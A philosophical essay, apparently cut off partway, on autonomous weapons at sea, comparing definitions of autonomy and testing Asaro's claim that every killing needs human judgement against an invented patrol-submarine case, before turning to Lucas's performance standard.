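# Autonomous weapons at sea and the human role in decisions to kill

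## Automated and autonomous weapons in naval war

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Navies have long used simpler, related weapons, such as the contact mine, which explodes when a hull touches it without anyone deciding at that moment to sink that ship. Sensors and software now make it possible for an uncrewed vessel to search a stretch of sea, sort the ships it detects and fire on some of them days after it last received an order. People dispute whether a navy may hand over the decision to kill in this way and, if it may not, why doing so is wrong even when the machine hits the right ship.

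Three philosophers have taken different positions in that dispute. Peter Asaro, in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), argued that every use of lethal force needs a considered human judgement about that particular use, however well a machine performs. George Lucas, a professor emeritus at the US Naval Academy, holds that a military may use a weapon that complies with the rules of war at least as well as people would in its place. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, conceded that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings, but still objected that killing by machine disrespects the enemy. Sparrow and Lucas nonetheless wrote a paper together, *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), which examined the problems that armed uncrewed vessels raise and deliberately left the general question about autonomous weapons open.

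### The steps of an attack

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At sea, finding means detecting that something is there, for example from a faint noise on sonar. Fixing means working out where it is and, as far as possible, what it is. Tracking means following its movement. Targeting means deciding to attack it and choosing a weapon. Engaging means firing, and assessing means checking what the shot did.

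Machines can do much of the finding, fixing and tracking without raising moral objections, since a radar that follows forty aircraft at once does not kill anyone. Asaro therefore draws the line at the fourth and fifth steps, and calls a system autonomous if it carries out either the targeting or the engaging independently of direct human control.

Engineers and officers describe human control over a weapon with the image of a loop. A human is in the loop when each attack needs a person's approval, on the loop when a person watches and can stop an attack, and out of the loop when no one can intervene in time. Existing naval weapons include examples of all three.

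Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles and low-flying aircraft. *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a legal study by Rebecca Crootof (2015), explains that the system collects data in real time and checks whether each object it detects is approaching the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it, and is travelling at a speed within a set range. If the object meets these criteria, the gun fires. Phalanx thus carries out every step from detection to firing, with a human "on the loop", meaning that a sailor can override it.

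Switching a weapon's operating mode can change the human's role. Crews can run the Phalanx gun under Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, which has four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, an operator controls decisions to use lethal force. In "casualty" mode, meant for a crew that can no longer act, the system fires in defence by itself. American forces took a land version of Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. That version recommends a response and an operator has a few seconds to give the command to fire, which puts the human in the loop rather than on the loop, as at sea.

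CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", is a torpedo launcher that the US Navy moors in deep water. When it detects the acoustic signature of an approaching enemy submarine, it releases a torpedo at it. People choose where to put the device and what kind of target it should listen for, and it then finds, identifies and attacks targets without human supervision. Sparrow and Lucas report that versions have been in use since 1979 without much international protest, and that they had caused no noncombatant casualties up to 2016.

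A contact mine is even simpler. It skips most of the steps in the chain, because the ship comes to the mine and the mine fires by one fixed rule. Weapons like this, which respond to a trigger in a predictable way, are called automated weapons.

### What counts as autonomous

People agree on how these devices work but disagree about which ones count as "autonomous". The definition affects the moral argument because a principle against autonomous weapons applies to every weapon the definition covers.

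Asaro gives the broadest definition, which includes any automated system that can start using lethal force when no person in charge of it has consciously and deliberately decided on that particular use. This definition covers contact mines. Asaro recognises this and calls mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defence systems "precursors" of the weapons that worry him. But if the new weapons are wrong because they lack that human decision, the same objection applies to mines.

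Sparrow calls a weapon autonomous if it can identify possible targets and choose among them without human oversight, but he adds the condition that it must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it is working perfectly. The condition excludes merely automatic systems, among which he names Phalanx. A mine does not meet it either, because the uncertainty about which ship will strike a given mine comes from the traffic, and the mine itself behaves predictably. Sparrow has in mind a machine whose choices people would have to explain case by case, by guessing at its "reasons". His clearest example is software that has learned from data.

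Crootof also distinguishes automated weapons, which merely react to triggers, from autonomous ones, which process information and reach a conclusion before they respond. Her test requires much less complexity than Sparrow's, so Phalanx counts as autonomous. She admits that critics could, with some justification, call the line arbitrary. A landmine that weighs whatever steps on it before exploding seems only slightly more sophisticated than an ordinary landmine. Sparrow's condition is open to the same complaint, because uncertainty, like complexity, comes in degrees.

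The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) gives the definition with the most practical weight. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes supervised systems such as Phalanx. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department is more permissive here than Asaro, because it calls a weapon semi-autonomous so long as a person selected the target, even if the machine controls when it fires and steers itself in the final approach. The directive does not cover mines.

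Long-range anti-ship missiles are difficult to classify because the same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the crew uses it. The crew fires it at a ship beyond the horizon, and the ship moves while the missile is in flight. Near the ship's expected position, the missile switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The U.S. Department of Defense counts such a weapon as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile fired at a particular flotilla that the crew has located can meet this condition, but one sent to look for any destroyer in the area is autonomous, because a type of ship is too general to count as a chosen target.

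| Weapon | Asaro | Sparrow | U.S. Department of Defense | Crootof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Inside the wording; a "precursor" | Not autonomous | Outside the directive | Automated |
| CAPTOR | Autonomous | Doubtful: its rule is fairly predictable | Outside the directive if it counts as a mine, otherwise autonomous | Autonomous |
| Phalanx, firing by itself | Inside the wording; a "precursor" | Not autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
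| Anti-ship missile, at a ship the crew selected | Not autonomous if a person decided on that ship | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Anti-ship missile, sent to search for a type of ship | Autonomous | Autonomous if its choices are complex enough | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Only some of these verdicts come directly from the sources. Sparrow excludes Phalanx, Crootof includes it, and the Department explicitly excludes mines. Most of the other verdicts come from applying a definition's wording to the weapon. The verdict on CAPTOR is the most contestable, since Sparrow and Lucas call it "arguably already autonomous" because no human has a direct say in the launch. That reasoning is closer to Asaro's test than to the one Sparrow proposed on his own in the same year.

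A definition of autonomy can also be so demanding that no weapon meets it. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of situational understanding, and treated everything below that as automated. Crootof objects that Britain's declared policy against using autonomous weapons then has almost no practical effect, because a weapon that chose its own victims would not count as autonomous. The objection seems right, because a definition that serves the moral question has to depend more on who selects the target than on how clever the machine is.

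Even the American wording leaves gaps. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets. Ships can also scatter, and a slow uncrewed boat gives them more time to do so. By the time the analysis appeared, the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

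### Why conditions at sea favour autonomy

A submarine survives by hiding, and any signal it sends may reveal its presence and position. Sparrow concludes that remotely operated submersibles cannot play a major part in future naval combat, because their operators would need regular contact with them. Sparrow and Lucas go further and treat the capacity to operate autonomously as a requirement for any effective uncrewed submarine. It is easier to keep a person in or on the loop for surface vessels, but the link may not last, because communication satellites would be among the first targets in a war between major powers.

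The need for speed is a separate pressure towards autonomy and leads to a different kind of weapon. A crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, possibly to several missiles at once, and a human who had to approve each shot might approve the last one too late. This argument for Phalanx supports defensive fire, mostly against objects with nobody aboard, supervised by a crew whose own lives depend on the result. Even so, naval air defences have killed people by mistake. The need for silence, by contrast, supports an offensive weapon that attacks crewed ships without supervision. The general acceptance of Phalanx is therefore weak evidence that people would, or should, accept an autonomous attack submarine.

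The third consideration is that there are fewer civilians at sea. According to Sparrow and Lucas, sonar and radar can tell military vessels from civilian ones more easily than armed people can be told from unarmed people on land. The difference is even greater underwater, because few civilian submarines have the size or sound of a military one, and those few work mainly around oil rigs and cables. Sparrow and Lucas expect that if robots ever learn to distinguish lawful targets anywhere, it will be on and under the sea. However, merchant ships and ferries still sail in wartime, and the high seas are open to everyone, so a patrol area with little civilian traffic may still have some.

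Cost and endurance also favor uncrewed submarines. They can be smaller and quieter than crewed ones, and they can wait for weeks because they do not need to surface for oxygen or return to port to exchange tired sailors.

### Uncrewed vessels in 2025 and 2026

Armed uncrewed boats predate the current debate. The US Navy tested one with machine guns in 2002 and fired missiles from it in 2012, and Israel has had an armed, remotely operated patrol boat, the Protector, since 2009. Asaro would have no objection to these boats as long as a person at a console chose the targets.

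Ukraine has the most experience using uncrewed boats in combat. Its Magura and Sea Baby boats have sunk or damaged several warships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and in May 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that missiles fired from Magura boats had shot down Russian fighter aircraft. Operators steer the boats by video link, so a human picks the target. Jamming gives Ukraine a reason to automate the last part of an attack, as it has already done in the air. When Ukrainian quadcopters struck Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their course and continue the attack after losing the signal.

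American plans began with uncrewed vessels that do not choose targets. Jonathan Panter's *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, from about 2023, describes plans for small and medium surface craft to serve as scouts, minesweepers and sensors, and for a large one to carry extra missiles for the fleet. Most of these systems separated sensing from shooting. With the large vessel, whoever orders the launch chooses the target, though nothing in the hull would prevent a navy from changing that later.

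By July 2026 no reports had appeared of the United States deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, according to Just Security. The same analysis mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as one that could eventually lead to such a deployment. It also suggests that the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, on a natural reading, does not currently authorize such deployments. That reading is debatable, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for most autonomous weapons, the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding, which they can grant or refuse. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a rule that a human must be in the loop, when US policy has no such rule. The lack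 of reports is better evidence than the directive that the United States has not deployed such a weapon, though secrecy limits what it can prove.

In September 2025, Australia ordered a fleet of large uncrewed submarines, the Ghost Shark, from the defence company Anduril for A$1.7 billion. The government listed strike and surveillance among their tasks, but that does not settle who approves an attack. If a submarine stays out of contact during its mission, a person can approve an attack only before it leaves. China showed large uncrewed submarines at its military parade in Beijing the same month. Outsiders cannot tell from the hulls on display whether a person would select the targets.

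The public record contains uncrewed vessels that attack ships under human direction and uncrewed submarines that travel far on their own, but no clear case of a vessel that both travels far and attacks ships without a human. Sparrow and Lucas thought in 2016 that development was heading towards such a vessel, a fully autonomous submarine with the same range of operations as a crewed one, and nothing since then suggests otherwise.

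### The rules of war and the patrol case

Moral philosophers distinguish the rules for going to war from the rules for conduct within it, called jus in bello. Soldiers and sailors can follow jus in bello even in a war that their government should never have started. Its legal counterpart is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify a target and limit civilian harm. They must spare anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or shipwreck.

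The moral rule of proportionality is stricter than the legal one in one respect. Lawyers usually weigh only civilian losses, whereas Sparrow and Lucas also count the lives of enemy combatants. In their example, a commander who knows that the enemy has signed a surrender effective the next day attacks a base full of soldiers who pose no immediate threat. Killing those soldiers would be wrong even though they are combatants.

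At sea these rules apply mostly to ships. An attacker can rarely strike some of the people aboard without endangering all of them, whatever their rank or job, so a person or machine that selects a warship as a target in effect selects its crew too.

In an invented example, the patrol case, an officer sends an armed autonomous submarine to a patrol area for 30 days during a war, with orders to attack enemy warships there. She knows the intelligence reports on the area and has no reason to doubt the machine. To stay hidden, the submarine sends and receives no communications. On day 19 it detects a ship, follows it, classifies it as an enemy frigate and fires a torpedo. The frigate, which has a crew of 150, sinks.

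A crewed submarine could lawfully have fired the same torpedo if the classification was correct, the frigate had not surrendered, no civilians were aboard or nearby, and sinking it brought a real military advantage. Here, the officer chose an area, a period and a class of target, and the machine took all six steps, including the two on which Asaro's test depends. The case fits all four definitions in the table fairly easily. No human made a specific decision about this frigate, "enemy warships" is a class and not a selected group, and the software classified the frigate from sensor data. Sparrow's extra condition is met if the software is so complex that nobody could have said, on the day the machine sailed, exactly which contacts it would accept as enemy warships, or why.

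On day 19 the officer is ashore, working on something else. She learns of the frigate's loss when the submarine returns, unless the enemy announces it first.

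## Asaro's argument that killing requires human judgement

The sinking in the patrol case was wrong by Asaro's principle, even if it met the ordinary standards of naval war, because no human considered on day 19 whether the 150 people on the frigate should die.

Asaro presents the principle as both legal and moral. He argues that the authority to start using lethal force "cannot be legitimately delegated to an automated process", and that a person must make a considered and informed decision in every case. The duty applies to individuals and states, in peacetime and in war, so it covers robots that guard prisons or borders as well as those that hunt ships.

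### The argument in five steps

Asaro spreads his reasoning across several parts of the article and does not number it. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Every person has a right to life, and others may override it only under limited conditions. In war, the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity (force must serve a military purpose) set those conditions.
2. Whether the conditions hold in a given case is a matter of interpretation. No fixed rule settles it in advance.
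3. Due process requires a human to make that interpretation, someone who can weigh conflicting readings of the case and whom others can question. A killing without this is arbitrary.
4. Someone who holds the authority to use lethal force may pass it only to another responsible human, and must then oversee that person's conduct.
5. A machine is not a responsible human. Therefore nobody may delegate to a machine the authority to start lethal force.

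The fourth step is based on how armed forces delegate authority. The authority to use force passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and the person at each level holds both that authority and the responsibility that comes with it. An officer can delegate the judgement of an attack to a subordinate, but she then has to supervise him. Since a machine cannot bear responsibility, delegation has to stop at the last human in the chain.

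Few people would reject the right to life or claim that a torpedo is a responsible agent. Most of the dispute is about interpretation and due process. Someone can agree that killing requires interpretation but deny that a human must do the interpreting.

### The Red Cross tests

Asaro's main example of interpretation concerns civilians who join in the fighting. They lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that sets three tests an act must pass to count as direct participation.

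Threshold of harm means that the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. Direct causation means that the harm should follow in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. Belligerent nexus means that the person designed the act to support one side to the detriment of another. Someone who shoots in self-defence against an unlawful attack may directly cause a lot of harm, but the act has no belligerent nexus.

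Suppose the skipper of a fishing boat sees a frigate and reports its position by radio. If he is guiding a submarine that is about to attack, he probably meets all three tests. If he is warning other boats about a large ship sailing without lights, he does not, even if he uses the same words on the same frequency. To tell the two cases apart, an attacker has to know who is listening and what the skipper is trying to do. Asaro argues that these judgements require an understanding of tactics, causes, and the social and psychological setting in which a person acts. He adds that the Red Cross presents its tests as guidelines rather than rules. They help a moral agent work through several layers of interpretation.

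The example supports the premise about interpretation, though less firmly than Asaro suggests. In the passage he quotes, the Red Cross claims that the three tests, applied together, "permit a reliable distinction" between taking part in the fighting and merely acting while a war is going on. More importantly, the tests apply to civilians. The crew of a frigate are combatants, so an attacker does not have to ask whether any of them is taking part in hostilities.

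### Can a machine do it, and ought it to?

Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make decisions about life and death to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. The moral question would remain even if a machine learned to apply the tests better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed translating the law of war into programming constraints, with an "ethical governor" that stops the weapon whenever a shot would break them. One could then ignore how soldiers and robots reach their decisions, count the mistakes each makes, and call whichever makes fewer the more ethical. Asaro replies that this comparison confuses the two questions.

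Asaro was sceptical that machines could exercise the judgement that killing requires. Computers beat chess grandmasters decades later than early enthusiasts had predicted, and chess has well-defined rules, whereas the law of war needs reinterpreting as circumstances change, sometimes within a day. Asaro wrote that no known algorithm could consider contradictory perspectives on a legal case and draw insight from them. That claim is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2012, because language models now routinely set out rival readings of a legal text, though the quality varies. But Asaro did not want his case to depend on what computers could not yet do. He wrote that unless somebody can show in principle that a machine should not make these decisions, we are left wondering when some clever programmers will build one that can.

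Asaro's argument in principle is that human judgement is constitutive of justice, meaning that it is part of what justice is and not only a means of getting correct results. If a court convicted someone using a program that predicts jury verdicts perfectly, the defendant would receive the verdict a jury would have given, but he would not have had a trial by jury. Asaro makes a similar claim about due process, which he describes as the right to question the rules and their application to one's case, and to appeal to human reason. It follows that there is "no measure of performance" at which a machine becomes an acceptable replacement for human judgement. He also mentions evidence that automating administrative decisions has mostly made them worse, but the constitutive claim does not depend on it.

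Asaro's argument is harder to apply to war than to trials. A trial exists to give the accused a hearing, but sinking a ship has no such purpose. Asaro connects the two cases by claiming that the law of war presupposes human agents. The law was written to govern human conduct, and he reads it as requiring combatants to think about what their actions will do and to use compassion as well as judgement. On this reading, combatants have a duty to deliberate about the loss of life, and a machine's calculation would not fulfil that duty even if the machine always chose correctly.

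Crootof denies that any such legal duty exists. She argues that no treaty provision requires a human to make a considered and informed decision before taking a life, and that customary practice is evidence against such a duty, since states use automated weapons with little criticism on this ground. She concludes that Asaro has made a moral claim, or at best a case for creating a new law. This seems right. Rules written when only people could decide to fire would naturally assume a human decision-maker, just as old traffic laws assumed a human driver, but that does not mean they require one. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Asaro co-founded with Sparrow and two others in 2009, has since urged states to respect a "Principle of Non-Delegation of the Authority to Kill". Its need to campaign for the principle suggests that states have not yet agreed on it.

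One moral objection to Asaro's principle is that it might lead to more deaths. Asaro replies that people can use the better machine without giving up human judgement. If software can tell civilians from combatants more accurately than soldiers can, it should advise them. He repeated this in an interview, Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), and described a gun that does not fire when someone points it at a civilian. A person still decides to kill, and the machine can only prevent it. He also doubted that greater accuracy means fewer deaths overall. By his account, American forces cut the cost of hitting a target about tenfold when they changed from unguided to precision bombs, and then their target lists grew tenfold. The case for accuracy leaves out this growth in targets, which also affects whether civilians are better off.

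The advisory design is a good solution when a person is available to take the advice, but nobody is available in the patrol case because the submarine cannot consult anyone while staying hidden. The navy must therefore either put a crew in danger or send an uncrewed submarine. Asaro also proposes remote control to keep soldiers out of danger while a human decides, but that fails underwater for the same reason.

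### Do attackers owe combatants due process?

Due process suits police work, where officers may normally kill only someone who poses a serious threat, so each killing needs a reason specific to that person. In war, an attacker may kill enemy combatants because of their status, whatever each one is doing at the time. A cook asleep below deck on a frigate is as lawful a target as the officer at the missile console. Neither gets a hearing, and a torpedo from a crewed submarine also comes without notice. If due process means a chance to contest the decision before it takes effect, combatants have never had it, so autonomous weapons do not deprive them of it.

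The 2012 article does not address this problem directly, but a defender of Asaro has several replies. One is that human rights still apply in wartime. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, human rights law applies alongside the law of armed conflict. But the relevant right is a right against arbitrary killing, and the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. That law allows killing by status, so this reply does not solve the problem.

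A more promising reply gives due process a thinner meaning. Asaro suggests that distinction requires an attacker to consider the lives an attack may take, as well as to sort people into combatants and civilians. On this view, the enemy sailor has no right to a hearing, but he is owed a responsible person who thinks about his death before causing it and can be questioned afterwards. A submarine captain meets that standard if he considers what he knows about the frigate before deciding to fire. The officer in the patrol case meets half of it. A court can ask her why she sent the submarine and what she knew about its software, but she has no answer about the frigate because she never considered it.

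That consideration would have changed nothing, so it is not obvious why it matters so much. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars who opposed a ban, said that the objection to removing the human agent rests on a moral principle that one either accepts or does not. Asaro answers at the end of his article that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control, supervision and responsibility. He made a stronger claim at the United Nations in May 2025, saying in ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) that any life lost by an algorithm's decision "is, by definition, taken arbitrarily".

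A killing can be arbitrary because there was no good reason for it, or because no one with the standing to judge the reason did so. The frigate's sinking was not arbitrary in the first sense, since the frigate was an enemy warship at war. It was arbitrary in the second, but saying so only repeats that no human decided, and Anderson and Waxman's complaint would still stand. Asaro's 2012 wording avoids this problem better than the later wording, because one could want a guarantee against bad killings for independent reasons. But people cannot give that guarantee, since human commanders also kill for bad reasons. Whether they do so more often than machines would is the empirical question again.

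In the Carnegie Council interview, Asaro offered a different basis for requiring human judgement. We permit killing in war, he said, only because a human moral agent is actively defending himself or another such agent against a threat. This would make the requirement a condition on the permission to kill, so the argument would not need to claim that the victim is owed a procedure. It also explains why a machine's accuracy would be irrelevant, since an accurate machine is still not an agent defending itself. But the law of war permits much more than defence against active threats, as the sleeping cook shows. People can also defend themselves with devices set up beforehand, and the officer could say that she was defending her country's sailors when she launched the submarine. To exclude her, Asaro has to rely entirely on the word "actively", and so on the timing of the decision.

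### How much interpretation is left at sea?

A navy identifies a warship by its class, and someone who knows that a ship is an enemy frigate usually knows that it is a lawful target, so the tests for direct participation rarely need to be applied. Crootof describes a parallel from the air, the Israeli Harpy, a loitering weapon that detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters. It cannot detect other kinds of target, so it attacks only radars. Whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit. If enemy frigates had a signature as distinctive, sorting them from other ships would be close to applying a fixed rule.

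Proportionality leaves more to interpret. Asaro argues that the value of a life or of a military objective is not a fixed quantity, and that in some ways people set these values as they make the judgement. If so, there may be no correct answer for a machine to find, which is a deeper objection than that such judgements are hard to program. But it cannot be quite true as it stands, because courts do assess these judgements. As Crootof explains, they ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have expected excessive civilian harm. That standard is loose, but it does not depend on what the commander decided. In open water with no civilians nearby, the legal question hardly arises, but the moral question remains of whether sinking the ship is worth the lives of its crew.

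Asaro's position on such targets appears to have changed. His 2012 principle has no exception for military vehicles. In 2020 he told Carnegie Council that campaigners were not trying to ban missile defences, because these mainly shoot at missiles and do not target vehicles or buildings with people inside. That reasoning clearly would not exempt a weapon that targets a frigate with 150 people aboard. The ICRAC statement of 2025 follows the Red Cross in proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A regulated weapon could select its own targets if they are military objects by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, and if humans can safely supervise the weapon. Asaro told the meeting that targeting people directly is morally different, in an important way, from targeting a tank while accepting that the people inside may die. In the first case, he said, the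 machine's goal becomes destroying a human being, whereas the proper goal in war is to remove a threat.

If that difference holds for tanks, it should hold for warships. The submarine's target was the frigate, and the deaths of its crew were an accepted result. Allowing such attacks is a large concession for an argument that started from considering human lives in every use of force. An algorithm's decision can kill a tank's crew as surely as an infantryman, and in the same speech Asaro called every such death arbitrary. Perhaps the statement is a compromise and not his full view, since he delivered it for a group and in support of a treaty that governments might accept. Or he may think that supervision supplies the missing judgement. On either reading, he would not permit the patrol submarine, because nobody supervises it.

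In the same statement, ICRAC also opposes letting machines target civilian objects at all, even those that an enemy uses for military purposes and that an attacker may lawfully strike. A merchant ship carrying ammunition could be such an object. An attacker has to find out what the ship is doing and how much its cargo matters, so Asaro's premise about interpretation largely holds here. His argument is therefore much stronger against an order to attack "ships supplying the enemy" than against an order to attack enemy warships.

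### Does a decision at launch count?

The officer in the patrol case did make a decision when she sent the submarine out to sink enemy warships. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, of the US Naval War College, think the human judgement belongs at this point. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they argue that autonomy changes only the stage at which people make the subjective decisions that the law requires. Programmers and officers decide in advance how much civilian harm or doubt should stop an attack, and turn these decisions into numbers that the software can apply. A commander then has to judge whether a weapon with those settings will behave lawfully in a particular place. The machine applies thresholds that humans chose, so they think humans are never really "out of the loop".

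Asaro's 2012 wording rules this out, because he says that a human must be meaningfully involved in deciding whether a weapon will actually use lethal force "in each case". In a talk that Stanford CIS reported in *Killer Machines and Sex Robots*, he called targeting a weapon one moral act and pulling the trigger another, and said that neither should become fully autonomous. Speaking for ICRAC in 2019, he asked for clear human judgements about every attack "at the time of that attack", and a way to suspend or abort it quickly. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic similarly says in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* that humans should control individual attacks and not only overall operations. By any of these standards, the officer authorised an operation, but no human made the decision to attack the frigate.

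Yet some delay between decision and death is unavoidable. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which could fly for a long time before it struck. A captain who fires a torpedo also makes the decision before it hits. It is also unclear how to count uses of force. Four torpedoes fired at one ship are presumably one use, but a barrage against a convoy might be one or a dozen. If a long flight and a salvo are acceptable, neither the delay nor the number of shots can explain what is wrong with the patrol case.

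With both the cruise missile and the ordinary torpedo, someone decided to attack that particular target. The officer decided only to attack a class of targets, "enemy warships", in a place where they might appear. The best version of Asaro's requirement is therefore that a human must have had the particular target in mind. That explains why he tolerates guided weapons but objects to approving targets in advance. In the 2025 ICRAC statement, he complained that machines designed to attack people "pre-authorize" the moral judgement to take their lives.

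Defenders of launch-time judgement also accept limits. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer a weapon runs after humans last programmed it, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes, and that the last chance to exercise judgement over underwater systems will most likely be at launch. Crootof argued in 2015 that a commander could not reasonably take responsibility for proportionality when a weapon goes on a long mission or into unknown territory, because too much could change. Thirty days alone at sea seems to be the kind of mission they were describing.

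The worry is weaker in the open ocean than in a town, though, because a judgement made at launch goes out of date more slowly where the targets are warships and other traffic is rare. In a town, people move and schools open and close, but an enemy frigate remains an enemy frigate until it surrenders or the war ends. This helps the officer answer Crootof's objection, which is about foreseeing results, but not Asaro's, because even if she had foreseen with certainty that the submarine would sink only lawful targets, she would not have decided to sink this particular ship.

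### Mines and homing torpedoes

If every killing needs a human decision about that target, navies have long violated the principle with contact mines and moored torpedo launchers such as CAPTOR. Crootof adds that Russia and China use a similar launcher, the PMK-2, and that the people who lay it do not know which ship it will attack. She criticizes Asaro for acknowledging such weapons without addressing how they undermine his theory.

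If a captain chooses a ship and an ordinary homing torpedo then steers itself towards it, a person has made the decision, as Asaro requires. He takes the same view of laser-guided missiles and satellite-guided bombs, because humans still control targeting and firing. A torpedo would breach his principle only if it lost its target and picked another on its own, or if someone fired it into an area to find whatever was there.

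Asaro objects to the absence of a human decision, and that decision is also absent when a mine explodes, so he cannot exempt mines from his argument as Sparrow can. Sparrow places antipersonnel mines at one end of a spectrum of autonomy and human beings at the other, and remarks that anyone who thinks of autonomous weapons as merely sophisticated landmines may find it hard to see what the fuss is about. He can say that a mine is too predictable to count as autonomous. Asaro notes that all these systems, however sophisticated, follow instructions that are almost entirely fixed and deterministic.

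Asaro could accept that his argument condemns mines. There is a precedent on land in the Mine Ban Treaty, which, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2018) points out, prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a human operator detonates. The legal difference is whether a person controls when the mine explodes and whom it hits, which is close to Asaro's own distinction. But the treaty covers only antipersonnel mines, and many states that gave those up still keep mines for use against ships. Human Rights Watch explains the rule by the greater threat that uncontrolled mines pose, which is a reason about who gets hurt. A state could accept that reason and still think that laying a mine across the approach to a naval base does not wrong the crew of a warship that hits it.

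Asaro also allows for exemptions. He says in the 2012 article that treaty negotiators could debate borderline cases such as reactive armour, which explodes outward to stop an incoming shell, and defences against ballistic missiles. His later explanation, that nobody is inside an incoming missile, fits the principle well, because a system that kills no one needs no decision to kill. But it does not cover every system he seems willing to allow. Phalanx can also fire at aircraft, which may have pilots, and the explanation does not apply to CAPTOR at all, because its targets are crewed submarines.

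The appeal to accepted weapons weakens Asaro's legal argument more than his moral one. States make the customary law of war partly through what they do and accept, so decades of tolerated sea mines are real evidence against an unwritten legal duty. They are much weaker evidence about right and wrong, because, as Asaro writes, a technology's existence does not make its use acceptable, and people have tolerated worse things than mines for longer. Still, someone who is confident that laying CAPTOR in a wartime strait was permissible has a reason to doubt Asaro's principle, and his only argument against that view is the principle itself.

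### The frigate on day 19

If the officer had sent a crewed submarine under the same orders and radio silence, she would have passed her authority to its captain. On day 19 he would have studied the contact, perhaps raised the periscope, and decided whether to fire. In most cases he would have fired for the same reason the machine did, which was that the contact was an enemy warship in his patrol area. If someone had asked him why he killed those people, he could not have said much more than the software's log would show.

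But the captain might have seen, for example, that the frigate had stopped to pick up survivors from a sunken ferry and had two hundred civilians on deck. The officer did not foresee this when she wrote the orders, and a program that looks for the sound and shape of a frigate would still identify the ship as one. The captain would have to ask what the ship was doing, how many people he would be killing and whether he could wait for a better moment. Asaro's second premise describes this kind of interpretation, and the example shows that even at sea, the class of a target does not always settle whether to attack it. A better machine, with a camera and more careful rules, might hold its fire in this case, so a defender of the machine can answer Asaro's objection at least in part with better engineering.

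In the original case there are no survivors on deck or anything else unusual that would alert a human to a mistake, so Asaro's argument depends entirely on the constitutive claim. The claim is that someone on the attacking side owed the 150 people attention before they were killed, even though that attention would not have saved them. The law of war does not clearly require this, and the analogy with courts does not establish it, because the crew would have had no hearing from a human captain either. Still, many people will find the claim persuasive, and it is hard to prove them wrong. Asaro's argument is weakest when the target is a lone warship in empty water, which is also where navies have the most reason to want an autonomous weapon.

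## Lucas's argument that performance is the test

George Lucas cares more about how well the submarine follows the law of war than about whether anyone considered the frigate's crew on day 19. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), he argues that a machine may replace people in combat if someone can show that it follows the law and its rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fire) as reliably and consistently as people do in similar circumstances. On this test alone, the submarine was an acceptable weapon if a human crew would have done no better.

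Lucas calls this performance standard the "modified Arkin test", after Arkin, who had proposed human soldiers as the benchmark. Sparrow considers Arkin's proposal crucial to the debate, because soldiers make many mistakes and the benchmark is therefore lower than it sounds. Lucas compares the test to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which a computer passes when people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. In both tests only behaviour counts, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the machine.

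### Working alone and being a moral agent

In September 2013 Lucas gave a talk at Santa Clara University. According to the Markkula Center's *Can a machine have a conscience?*, he answered the title question with a definite "no". He thought a better question was whether engineers could design a robot that complies with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and his answer to that was "maybe". Viodi's report of the talk, *Robot Morality* (2013), presents him as believing they can. "Maybe" is closer to his published position, which makes the use of a machine depend on tests it could fail.

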